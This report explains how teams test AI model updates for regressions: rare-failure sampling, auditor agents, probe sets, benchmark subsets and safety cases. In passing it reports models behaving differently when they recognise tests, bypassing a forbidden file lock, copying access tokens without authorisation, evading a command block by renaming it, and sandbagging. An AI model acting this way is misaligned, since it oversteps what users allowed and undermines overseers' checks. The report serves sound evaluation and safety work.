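A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but when a monitor rated how much this awareness had influenced the model's decisions, from 0 to 4, the average was 1.14 in the scheming tests and almost zero in real conversations. Comparing versions doesn't necessarily cancel out this effect. If an update makes a model better at spotting tests, its failure rate on them may drop while its behaviour with users stays the same or gets worse. A team can partly guard against this by recording how often each version mentions being tested, alongside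 how often it fails. This check works only as long as the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, which Williams and colleagues warn may not last.

### Failures too rare to sample

Replaying more traffic doesn't solve the problem of very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require replaying about 30 million. Even if the smaller replay included a failure, a grader that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would mix it in with about 100 false alarms. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages.

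*Importance sampling* is the standard remedy. The team deliberately draws too many risky prompts, then gives each one less weight to make up for it. If *P*(*x*) is the share of a prompt in real traffic, *Q*(*x*) its share in the sample, and *f*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

(1/*n*) Σ *f*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ*) / *Q*(*xᵢ*)

Suppose all the failures come from conversations about one unusual drug interaction. These make up one conversation in 100,000, and the model gets 1% of them wrong, so the overall failure rate is one in 10 million. The team replays 5,000 of these conversations and 5,000 others, and should see about 50 failures. Each drug conversation is 50,000 times more common in the sample than in traffic, so it gets a weight of 1/50,000, and the estimated overall failure rate comes out at one in 10 million. Uniform sampling could not reliably detect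 these failures even with a million replies. But the team needs a way to recognise drug conversations with little compute, because it would have to search about 500 million conversations to find 5,000.

The larger danger is that the search misses some risky prompts. If a fifth of the dangerous drug conversations use slang that the search doesn't recognise, they stay among the ordinary ones. The sample of 5,000 ordinary replies will almost certainly include none of those failures, and the estimate will be a fifth too low. In about one sweep in 10,000, the sample will include one such failure, weighted as an ordinary reply, and the estimate will be about 2,000 times too high. The method is right on average, but any single estimate can be badly wrong, and one that is too low looks normal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem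 under-coverage.

Pinterest's system includes two safeguards that a sweep could also use. A risk score makes suspicious items more likely to enter the sample, but every item keeps some chance of selection, including those with no score. The system also reports the *effective sample size*, which is (Σ*a*)²/Σ*a*² for weights *a* and shows how much information is lost because the weights are uneven. In the drug example it is 5,000, so for estimating any ordinary behaviour, the sample is in effect half its actual size.

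When failures cluster tightly, sampling more heavily where they occur can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of a small model's errors came from variants in which a particular fraction was 2/7. They started with random variants, then repeatedly shifted their sampling towards the values that had produced failures. In the best case, they needed 156 times fewer answers than uniform sampling for the same precision. Real conversations don't have such well-defined values to vary, so a team should expect a smaller reduction.

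A failure can also be rare because the model seldom gives the bad answer, even when it gets the same prompt many times. Deployment Simulation draws only one reply per conversation, so it has little chance of catching such a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

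Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities by altering the model's internal activations to make it less safe and sampling from this altered version. They weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang and colleagues instead trained an altered copy, and estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling. The models were small, and the events were simple, such as the appearance of a particular token. Both methods need access to a model's internals, which developers have but most of their customers don't.

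Red-teaming also finds rare failures, but because testers search for the prompts that cause them, it doesn't show how often the model will fail. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) try to do both by searching in stages for increasingly extreme responses while tracking their probability. However, they use artificial strings of words as prompts, and they caution that their results are not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

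### Auditors that invent their own scenarios

The methods so far depend on a grader that has been told which failures to count. Finding failures that nobody has identified yet requires exploration, and automated auditing agents can do some of it. An *auditor* model invents a situation and plays the user and the tools, the *target* model responds over several turns, and a *judge* model scores the transcript.

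Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, is the best-known example. It starts from short "seed instructions" that describe a kind of situation and leave the details to the auditor. Petri 2.0 comes with 181 of them, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). That paper limited each audit to 30 auditor turns. A similar tool, Bloom, generates scenarios for a behaviour that the user specifies and measures how often and how severely it occurs, so it is better suited to measuring a known concern than to finding an unknown one.

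The cost of sampling this broadly is modest. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with deliberately hidden behaviours, ran 106 default seeds from Petri three times on each model, producing about 318 transcripts. At $1.84 per transcript, if each costs as much as an average agentic run, that is about $585 per version. The judge scored each transcript for how concerning it was and for unprompted bizarre behaviour. Such general scores can catch failures that no specific category covers. AuditBench then kept the 50 highest-scoring transcripts for closer study. One person on a team could read 50 transcripts in a day or two.

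However, 318 transcripts from 106 situations are a small sample, and the auditor invented the situations, so the results don't show how often the model fails for real users. The results also depend on the auditor's instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that what an auditor draws out of a model can depend on the background material the auditor has. A team comparing two versions should therefore keep the auditor, its instructions and the judge the same.

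Invented scenarios are also easier to recognise as tests. Lim and Neo had a judge compare audit transcripts with real coding sessions and choose the more realistic one. The judge chose Petri's transcripts 29% of the time, even with a prompt designed to make them more natural. It chose real sessions judged the same way 43% of the time.

Their alternative, the continuation audit, starts from a real session. One model picks a natural place to cut the session off, and the auditor takes over for up to three exchanges. The judge reads the whole transcript but scores only what the target does after the cut. These transcripts won 42% of the time, almost the same as the real sessions, though the comparison used only ten sessions. In 900 audits, no target model stated outright that it was in a test, and five seemed unsure. Anthropic used a similar approach in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, starting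 some audits from its staff's coding sessions.

Lim and Neo used the method to look for overeagerness, in which a model exceeds its instructions while trying to help. They ran three scenarios on Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one, the model's login fails and a colleague's working credentials are in a nearby file. In another, the file it needs to edit is locked. In the third, the user asks questions but never requests a change. Each model had the highest rate of overeagerness in a different scenario. Kimi K3 also kept getting around the file lock after written project instructions forbade it, while the other two stopped completely. Average scores on a general scale from 1 to 10 did not reveal these differences, as all three models scored between 1.38 and 1.53.

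Some of the most striking cases in recent system cards came from monitoring real use rather than from audits. OpenAI monitored its internal traffic and found GPT-5.6 Sol copying access tokens to another computer to restart a stalled job, when the user had asked only to keep the job alive. Through its own monitoring, Anthropic found Mythos 5 getting past a block on a command by renaming the command. In both cases the model pursued the user's goal in a way the user hadn't authorised, which is hard to anticipate when writing a seed instruction.

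An auditing system that reads replayed conversations can find failures in situations the team didn't anticipate, but it still has to notice them. Williams and colleagues report that theirs would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Calculator hacking is the only new form of misalignment they know of in the traffic they studied, and it was common, so it gives limited evidence about subtler failures. For GPT-5.4, they assumed that the audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, it could reliably detect behaviours that occur in at least 0.003% of replies, or about one in 35,000. Once an audit finds a new behaviour, the team can write a grader for it and count it in every later sweep.

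## Fixed probe sets for properties known to break

When an audit finds a new kind of failure, the team has a prompt that caused it and knows what a bad answer looks like. The team should add that prompt to the probe set it reruns on every version, because a random sample taken after the next update might not contain a similar one. The probe set costs little to run and is good at detecting the failures it targets, but it doesn't replace the broad sample.

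### Collecting the probes

A team's own past failures are the best source of probes. For the home-insurance assistant, these might include a customer's complaint that it wrongly told him his policy covered a burst pipe, a jailbreak that a tester reported, and a reply that crashed the website because the model put a friendly sentence before the data. Before adding a probe, the team should run it ten times on the version that failed. If that version passes every time, the probe doesn't reproduce the failure and needs rewriting.

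The team can look next at saved results from earlier updates, because a property that has changed once may change again, even if the earlier change stayed within acceptable limits. For behaviours that haven't failed yet, the team can borrow from published lists. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) sorts the risks of products such as clinical research software into six categories and suggests a type of test for each. One category is advice outside the product's scope, as when an assistant built to answer questions about trial paperwork recommends a treatment.

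One saved failure can yield several kinds of test. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that improve by rewriting their own "skills" (stored instructions and helper code) while the model's weights stay the same. The system writes eight tests per skill from records of past successes and failures. These tests check the final answer, the steps the agent took, or whether a known mistake recurs. In one example, an edit improves how a search skill ranks passages but silently drops the step that removes duplicates. A test of the answer alone can miss this fault because the answer stays correct whenever a search returns no duplicates, but a test of the steps catches it. Without the tests for known mistakes, the agents lost 4.1 points more accuracy on old tasks.

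### Expected results, graders and limits

Before testing an update, the team should write down each probe's expected result, its grader and the limit that triggers escalation. The table does this for six behaviours that tend to break, assuming 400 probes for each of the first five and 100 tasks for the last. The limits are only illustrations.

| Behaviour | Sample probe | Expected result | Grader | Escalate if |
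|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Asks for help making a nerve agent | Declines, with no useful detail | Language model with a rubric, then a person | A failure recurs on rerunning |
| Over-refusal (declining harmless requests) | Asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer | Answers normally | Language model with a rubric | 12 more failures than the reference model |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | User insists that a wrong sum is right | Keeps to the right answer | Comparison with a stored answer | 12 more failures |
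| Deception | Asks whether the model ran tests that it skipped | Admits it skipped them | Language model that can read the log | 12 more failures |
| Format compliance | Asks for data in JSON, a standard format, and nothing else | Valid JSON with the right fields | Program | 12 more failures |
| Tool-call safety | Asks for an empty temporary folder, next to customer records | Deletes only the temporary files | Program that checks the files afterwards | An unauthorised action recurs on rerunning |

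At the earlier prices of ten cents per answer and $1.84 per agentic run, this set costs $384 per version.

The limit of 12 comes from the same coin-toss reasoning as McNemar's test. Suppose an unchanged model gets a different verdict on 5% of the probes when the team runs them twice, so 20 of the 400 flip. For failures to rise by at least 12, at least 16 of those 20 must change from pass to fail, which has a 0.6% chance of happening. An update that raises the true failure rate by five percentage points will exceed the limit about 91% of the time, but one that raises it by three points will exceed it only about half the time.

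For refusals and tool calls, a team may want to escalate after a single failure. But if the model fails each refusal probe 0.1% of the time, a set of 400 will produce at least one failure in about a third of runs, even if the update changed nothing. The team can rerun the failed probe 20 times on both the old and new versions and escalate if the new one fails more often.

Requiring a perfect score has the same drawback. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes rules that a company could set for a coding assistant before accepting a new model from its supplier. In the paper's example, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all JSON must be valid, and there must be no security violations. A model that produces valid JSON 99% of the time would break the JSON rule in 63% of runs of 100 prompts. The paper acknowledges that its limits are intuitive and uncalibrated.

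A fixed probe set should include both refusal and over-refusal probes, because an update can improve a model's results on one and worsen them on the other. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. The models that did best at refusing harmful requests tended to do worst on harmless requests that looked harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A team that ran only the refusal probes could mistake a model that refuses every request for an improved one.

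The grader also needs a rule for refusals in the other categories. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* counts a refusal as a good result on probes about dangerous content but leaves it out of the rate for sycophancy or deception, because a model that declines to answer has neither flattered nor lied. Leaving refusals out is sensible, but it can distort comparisons. Suppose the reference model answers all 400 sycophancy probes and gives sycophantic answers to 40, a rate of 10%. If the updated model declines 200 probes and gives sycophantic answers to 30 of the rest, its rate is 15%, even though it gave 10 fewer sycophantic answers. The benchmark reports refusal rates separately, and a team should do the same.

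### What probe sets have found

The same work provides the best evidence for keeping a separate score for each behaviour. Its benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours: deception, sycophancy, hallucination, discrimination, abuse, hostility to humans, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and compared the scores of the 104 resulting models with those of the originals. They also tested every fine-tuned model on the eight questions from the insecure-code experiment, to see what that popular short test would miss.

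EMERGE reports each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If a model was deceptive on 60% of the probes before fine-tuning and 72% afterwards, the shift is 0.12/0.40, or 0.3. The original models were already deceptive on between 46% and 70% of the probes, so a large shift in deception corresponds to a smaller rise in percentage points.

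The short test was a good guide to the overall amount of change, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 104 models, but it was much worse at showing what had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour, most often deception when the difference was large. Averaged over the eight models, a set of wrong maths answers and a set of insecure code both scored zero on the short test. A team that relied on it would have passed both, even though the maths data had shifted deception by 0.31 and the insecure code had shifted discrimination by 0.18.

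Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences may not recur. The models also varied widely, with an average shift of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached less of the Qwen model's unusual architecture. A team that switches base models therefore can't assume that the weak points will be the same, and should rerun its whole probe set before deciding which parts matter.

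Alteron (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, uses probes that need no language model as grader. It alters a labeled example in a way that should have a known effect, then checks whether the model responds accordingly. Adding spaces or a typing error to a film review shouldn't change its classification, while inserting "not" should reverse it. Alteron compares two versions of a model only on examples that both classified correctly before the alteration, so a general loss of accuracy doesn't count as a loss of robustness.

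They tested three successive updates: retraining, distillation into a smaller model, and quantisation. Of 81 comparisons, 16 showed a regression, and 11 of these were serious enough to block a release under the tool's rules. All involved superficial changes to the text, such as spaces, capitals and typing errors. Distillation caused the most regressions, and quantisation caused only one. After retraining, one model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 46% to 73%. But on 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed correct when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

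The models were small BERT-type classifiers, which predate chatbots, so the 16 in 81 figure does not predict the result for a modern assistant. The method is easier to carry over, since a team can add a typing error to any prompt. But Alteron's practice of comparing each version with the last accepted one is best avoided, because it can miss slow drift that comparison with a fixed reference model would reveal.

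Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, with 25 probe prompts they wrote about authentication, data validation and structured output. They ran each prompt three to five times by hand in the web interface. Authentication and database functions stayed stable across models, while structured output varied much more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Haiku 3.5 added explanations when the prompt asked for code only. Any of these changes would break a program that expected the old format, even if the content was right.

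The study is too small to give failure rates, and some of its comparisons are between models of different sizes rather than successive versions. The researchers saw Sonnet 4 pass every test of a database function one day and fail one the next, and suspected a silent change by the provider. Chance could also explain this, because a model that fails a prompt 20% of the time will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time. The result is most useful as a reason to score format separately, because a program can grade format at almost no cost.

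### Cutting a large benchmark down to size

Instead of writing probes, a team can take them from an existing benchmark, but large benchmarks are slow to rerun. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its main benchmark has only 519 questions but takes about three hours to run. Researchers have therefore looked for small subsets that predict the full score.

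The best-known method, tinyBenchmarks, dates from 2024. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) sets out a version of it step by step.

1. Record which questions each of many earlier models answered correctly.
2. Sort the questions into 100 groups, so that questions in a group have similar patterns of right and wrong answers across the models.
3. Keep the most typical question from each group, called the anchor, and weight it by the group's share of the benchmark.
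4. Run the new model on the 100 anchors and add up the weighted results.

tinyBenchmarks also uses *item response theory* (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, to predict the answers to questions it didn't ask. In a common form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance and a model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance. The results of earlier models supply *a* and *b* for every question. A new model's answers to the anchors then give an estimate of *θ*, which predicts the rest.

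The same formula allows *adaptive testing*, in which a program estimates the model's ability after each answer and picks the most informative question to ask next. A question's information is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is highest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly.

Later methods differ mainly in how much data they need from earlier models. According to *MINCE* (2026), tinyBenchmarks used data from 395 models and metabench (2025) used data from more than 5,000. MINCE needs data from seven, because it uses simulation only to decide how many questions are enough.

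*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) adaptively selected six questions from the 5,694 in AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark. These ranked ten previously unseen models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with an average correlation of 0.91. But the benchmark covers 314 categories of risk, so six questions leave at least 308 untested. The method needs so few questions because it treats safety as a single ability, whereas a team looking for regressions wants to know whether one category has changed on its own.

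Careful selection helps less with larger subsets. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten adaptively chosen questions estimated scores on several benchmarks with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, random selection was at least as good on five of the eight benchmarks. In She and Lin's comparison, 200 random questions estimated the agent's full score with an average error of 1.79 points. The error was 1.40 for a fixed subset spread across difficulty levels and 1.03 for the best adaptive method. The fixed subset of 200 was therefore about as accurate as 260 random questions.

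She and Lin nevertheless deployed the fixed subset. Adaptive testing has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question, while a fixed set can run in parallel and lets engineers compare versions question by question. They also tried reusing old results for questions the agent had consistently passed or failed. This was less accurate than random sampling for the same amount of work, and it is a bad idea for regression testing because it assumes the agent will still pass what it used to pass.

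Choosing questions by their information has a milder version of that problem. If two questions have the same *a*, one that a model passes 99% of the time provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as one it passes half the time. Selection therefore tends to drop questions that every sound model gets right. This is as risky for a regression test as dropping prompts that seldom flip, as Kübler and colleagues do. Spagliardi and colleagues also discard questions on which models almost never differ, which makes sense for ranking models but not for finding regressions.

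### When a new model's errors break the pattern

All these shortcuts, except plain random sampling, assume that the same questions will be hard for a new model as for earlier ones. Suppose a benchmark has 14,000 questions and 100 anchors, and a fine-tune ruins the answers to 140 questions on one subject. If those questions are scattered across the groups, there is about a 37% chance that none of them is an anchor. On average, only one anchor will change, and a tester would put that down to noise.

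*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) tested this assumption. The researchers used the results of 30 earlier models to select 10% of the questions from each of seven benchmarks, then predicted the full scores of new models. When the new models resembled the old ones, the best method had a typical error of 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for a random 10% of questions. They then chose the questions using only the weaker half of the models and tested the predictions on the strongest 30%.

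| Method | Similar models | Much stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues' best method | 1.9 points | 11.4 points |
| tinyBenchmarks' method | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Random 10% | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Random 10%, with corrected predictions | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The method that had been most accurate was now off by more than 11 points, while the error from random sampling hardly changed. The method in the last row works like the prediction-powered inference described earlier. It uses old results to predict results on the unasked questions, then uses the random sample to correct those predictions.

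A new model from an unfamiliar family was a much smaller problem. When Bowyer and colleagues held out whole families, such as all the Llama models, their best method's error stayed at 1.9 points. But *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) found that, with families held out, IRT did well on tests of law, medicine and mathematics but much worse than every other method on a translation benchmark.

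None of these experiments used a narrow fine-tune, the case that matters most here. The nearest evidence is that models with similar totals often fail on different questions. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, describe two models whose totals differed by 14 out of 5,761, and show that scores can partly reflect a tendency to do better when the correct answer takes a particular form. Among Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 134 models, 41 pairs were so close in ability that a 40-question test couldn't tell them apart on any of the eight benchmarks. The typical pair still disagreed on 1,052 questions, about a fifth of the total. EMERGE's pairs with identical scores on the short test also suggest that fine-tuning can produce models that score alike but fail on different questions.

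IRT offers a warning signal called *person fit*, which measures how improbable a model's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones stands out even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person fit on sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance in a test. When they told models to be especially cautious in one harm category or after a trigger phrase, person fit flagged 80 to 100% of the runs. When the instruction applied to every question, it flagged only 35%, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Also comparing the model's ability with its own past results raised detection to 94 to 97%.

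An update that damages one subject might produce a similar odd pattern, though the researchers didn't test fine-tuned models. The statistic requires no further testing once the answers are in. However, the researchers set it to flag 10% of ordinary models, so a team that updates monthly should expect about one false alarm a year.

She and Lin recommend recalibrating a subset after any material change to the model, prompts or tools, and periodically running the full benchmark to check it. They acknowledge that they measured errors in scores and rankings, not missed regressions. Their advice is sound but incomplete, because a subset is least trustworthy right after an unusual update, and the team may be relying on it to find out whether the update was unusual. A stratified random sample of the benchmark is safer for regression testing, though anchors are good enough for tracking the overall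 score between similar checkpoints.

### How probes wear out

A probe set becomes less useful when it *saturates*, meaning that almost every model passes it. On Anthropic's red-teaming benchmark, a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues, 67 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues tested scored above 95%. The benchmark is therefore a poor way to tell which model is safest. Saturation matters less for regression testing, because a probe that every good version passes can still detect a bad one.

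Saturated probes may be so easy that they miss a moderate decline, as happened with OpenAI's old prompts on extremist content. If a team has an old version of the model with the fault, it can test the probe on that version. If the faulty version passes, the probe is useless and the team should drop it. If the probe still detects the fault and the failure would be serious, the team should keep the probe and add a harder one.

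*Leakage* means that the probes, or something close to them, have entered the training data. EMERGE couldn't rule this out for its items, which come from established benchmarks. A company can also cause leakage by accident. For example, someone fixes the burst-pipe error by adding the customer's question and a correct answer to the next fine-tuning dataset, while a colleague adds the same question to the probe set. The next version will pass, but it may have learned only that one answer.

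*Tuning against the probes* can do similar damage without any leak. If a team trains ten candidates and releases the one with the fewest failures, part of that candidate's advantage is luck. Suppose each candidate has a 5% chance of failing each of 400 probes, independently. The lowest of the ten measured failure rates will average about 3.4%, even though that candidate is no better than the others. Testing the chosen candidate again on fresh probes removes this bias.

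In the agents that Yi and colleagues studied, a rewritten skill that failed a test could be repaired up to three times using feedback, so updates could become fitted to the tests. When tests required an exact match to a saved answer, updates passed about 97% of the tests they had been exposed to but only 71.0% of hidden ones, which included rewordings of the same tasks. When tests checked general properties, such as whether an answer had the same meaning or the agent had taken a required step, the figures were 96.1% and 90.3%. With exact matching, the system also ultimately rejected 33% of proposed updates, compared with about 14% for the full system, and the agents learned new tasks less well.

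The researchers kept the tests fixed while a skill was under repair. When they wrote new tests for each attempt, 24% of the repaired versions that passed worsened performance on old tasks, compared with 9% when the tests stayed fixed. A team fine-tuning a model can take the equivalent precaution by finishing its evaluation of an update before editing the probes that the update failed.

### Replacing probes and keeping the comparison

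Paraphrasing the probes is the cheapest way to reduce the effect of leakage and tuning, but a new wording can be harder or easier than the old one. If the reference model fails 4% of the original probes and 6% of the paraphrases, an update that also fails 6% of the paraphrases performs the same, but it will look worse when compared with the 4% on file. The team therefore has to run the reference model on the paraphrases too, which costs $40 for 400 answers.

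A *held-out twin* is a second probe that tests the same property with different details. The team uses one probe from each pair openly in everyday testing and keeps the other sealed for occasional checks. Suppose 200 pairs start with a pass rate of 90% on both halves. A year later, the current version passes 98% of the open half and 91% of the sealed half. The gap is more than three standard errors, so most of the improvement on the open half probably comes from familiarity with those probes.

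Twins preserve comparability better than paraphrases, because the sealed half stays the same from year to year. But a team with 400 probes can use only 200 for routine checks, which makes the smallest detectable change about 1.4 times larger. The sealed half also gradually becomes less useful as an independent check if the team looks at it often and changes the model in response.

*Retirement rules* specify when to remove a probe from the set. A probe's expected result can become wrong, for instance when an insurer changes its policy terms, and the probe will then block a correct update. Yi and colleagues simulated this by recording the faulty outputs of 60 skills as if they were right, and the resulting tests blocked 31% of correct fixes. Retiring any test that contradicted an answer known to be correct cut this to 8% and raised the share of missed regressions by only one percentage point.

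They also compared policies for refreshing the whole suite as the agents' tasks changed. The second column gives the share of old tasks that resembled at least one test, and the third gives the accuracy the agents lost on old tasks.

| Policy | Old tasks with a similar test | Accuracy lost | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change the tests | 71% | 10.6 points | 11.2% |
| Add tests but never remove any | 81% | 8.5 | 12.6% |
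| Rewrite every 50 rounds | 86% | 7.3 | 14.0% |
| Rewrite after every update | 89% | 6.9 | 23.5% |

Occasional rewriting gave most of the benefit at little extra cost, but only 78% of the kinds of behaviour tested at the start still had a test at the end. Carrying over every test marked as critical raised this to 91%. A team that refreshes its probes should likewise require a stated reason for dropping any that guards against serious harm.

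Replacing any probes means new scores can't be compared directly with old ones, and how much this matters depends on whether the old versions of the model still run. A developer that keeps its reference model's weights can run the new probes on both versions, and the comparison is as good as before. A company that rents a model from a provider may lose access to the old version. It should run both probe sets on the last version it can still reach and use the difference to adjust older scores. If that version fails 4% of 400 old probes and 6% of 400 new ones, the adjustment is two percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. That error carries over into every later comparison with older versions, and it grows to about 2.2 points after a second such replacement. Replacing only part of the set at a time makes the adjustment smaller.

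## Putting catastrophic-risk claims first

If a team simply adds up failures, a rude answer counts as much as a usable recipe for a nerve agent. To decide which tests to spend the most on, the team can start from the catastrophic-risk claims that justify the release and trace each one to its evidence. After an update, it works out which of those claims the change has put in doubt and tests them first.

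### From a claim to its evidence

Engineers in dangerous industries set out this reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies the practice to frontier AI and stresses that engineers maintain the safety case from the start of development until they retire the system.

*Safety Cases* (2024) shows how to turn a feared outcome into something a team can measure. The team names an outcome, such as terrorists using the model to develop a bioweapon, and lists the strategies that could lead to it, such as asking a chatbot for detailed instructions. For each strategy, it designs a *proxy task* that is safe to run and that the model would have to be able to do for the strategy to work. In this example, the proxy task is to score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon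 development. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same approach to cyberattacks and also requires the developer to explain why failing the evaluation is good evidence that the model can't do the task.

Once a team has written down the links, it can see which ones an update affects. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that the team needs to recheck only the links whose subject, conditions or assumptions the update changes. The team can often keep its task definitions and scoring procedures, but if the model has changed materially, it needs new evidence about the model's outputs. For example, if a model gains web browsing, the team can reuse its biology questions but not the old scores.

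A *dynamic safety case* is one that the developer revises with every such change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give a template whose top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Four things support the claim:

- the team followed its change-control procedure;
- safety benchmarks show no statistically significant decline from the previous version;
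- *safety performance indicators*, which are running measurements tied to particular claims, stay within limits declared in advance;
- an audit trail shows that someone checked and approved the revised case.

The benchmark condition is too easy to meet. A team would do better to use a non-inferiority margin, as Lee and colleagues do in another of their templates, and to compare against a fixed reference model. The indicators are the most useful part, because a claim with no measurement tied to it can stop being true without anyone noticing.

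Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a similar layout, with eight numbered claims about misalignment. The third is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. It rests on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how the company trained these particular models, and an assessment of their behaviour. An ordinary fine-tune would leave the first two kinds of evidence mostly intact, but it adds a training step that the analysis didn't cover and makes the behavioural assessment out of date. Anthropic can therefore update such an argument without rewriting it, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 does present its alignment risk "as a delta".

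### Cannot, is prevented, is not inclined

*Safety Cases* compares an AI system to someone who hasn't stolen a diamond, who might be an infant, in jail, or honest. Similarly, a claim that a model is safe can rest on its inability to cause harm, on controls that prevent harm, or on its trustworthiness. Each kind of claim needs its own tests.

| Claim | Cheap test that can reopen it | Expensive test that can restore it |
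|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | Automated questions and short tasks, on a version that doesn't refuse | Human uplift study, expert-run tasks or a realistic cyber range |
| Safeguards prevent it | Replay of known jailbreaks, and a check that the filters are on | New search for jailbreaks by experts or strong automated attackers |
| The model is not inclined to do it | Automated audits and replayed conversations | Long realistic agentic tests, study of the model's internals and monitoring of real use |

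The claim that a model is unable to cause catastrophic harm is the easiest to carry over from one model to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, reports that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier beyond larger models it had already assessed. It also rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models, so Anthropic still had to assess separately whether the model was inclined to cause such harm.

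When cheap tests are inconclusive, the developer may need evidence from people. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes human uplift trials as most useful when other proxy tasks don't show how much a model would help an attacker. For the most advanced capabilities, good cheap tests may not exist. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations. Anthropic's claim that the model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A survey is inexpensive, but staff have to work with a model for a while before they can answer, so a team can't run one on every checkpoint.

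Once a model has a dangerous capability, the case for releasing it depends on safeguards rather than inability. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new one. The case for releasing Fable 5.1, the version for general use, therefore relied on filters for known weapons and on the model's inability for new ones. An update that weakened the filters would undermine only the first argument. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the second and noted that it depended on evaluations requiring extensive human work. The newest automated test it identified for that threshold dated from May.

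Replaying old attacks is an obvious, inexpensive way to test a safeguard. OpenAI does this to check that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a later update lowered Astra's rate to 59%, the claim that the safeguard works would need to be reassessed. But a score of 91.5% doesn't establish that claim either. If the other 8.5% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once 83% of the time, unless another layer such as account monitoring stopped them. Attackers also invent new methods, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) lists the discovery of clever jailbreaks as one reason to revise a safety case. Restoring the claim therefore requires a new search for weaknesses,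 and the results of that search will also go out of date.

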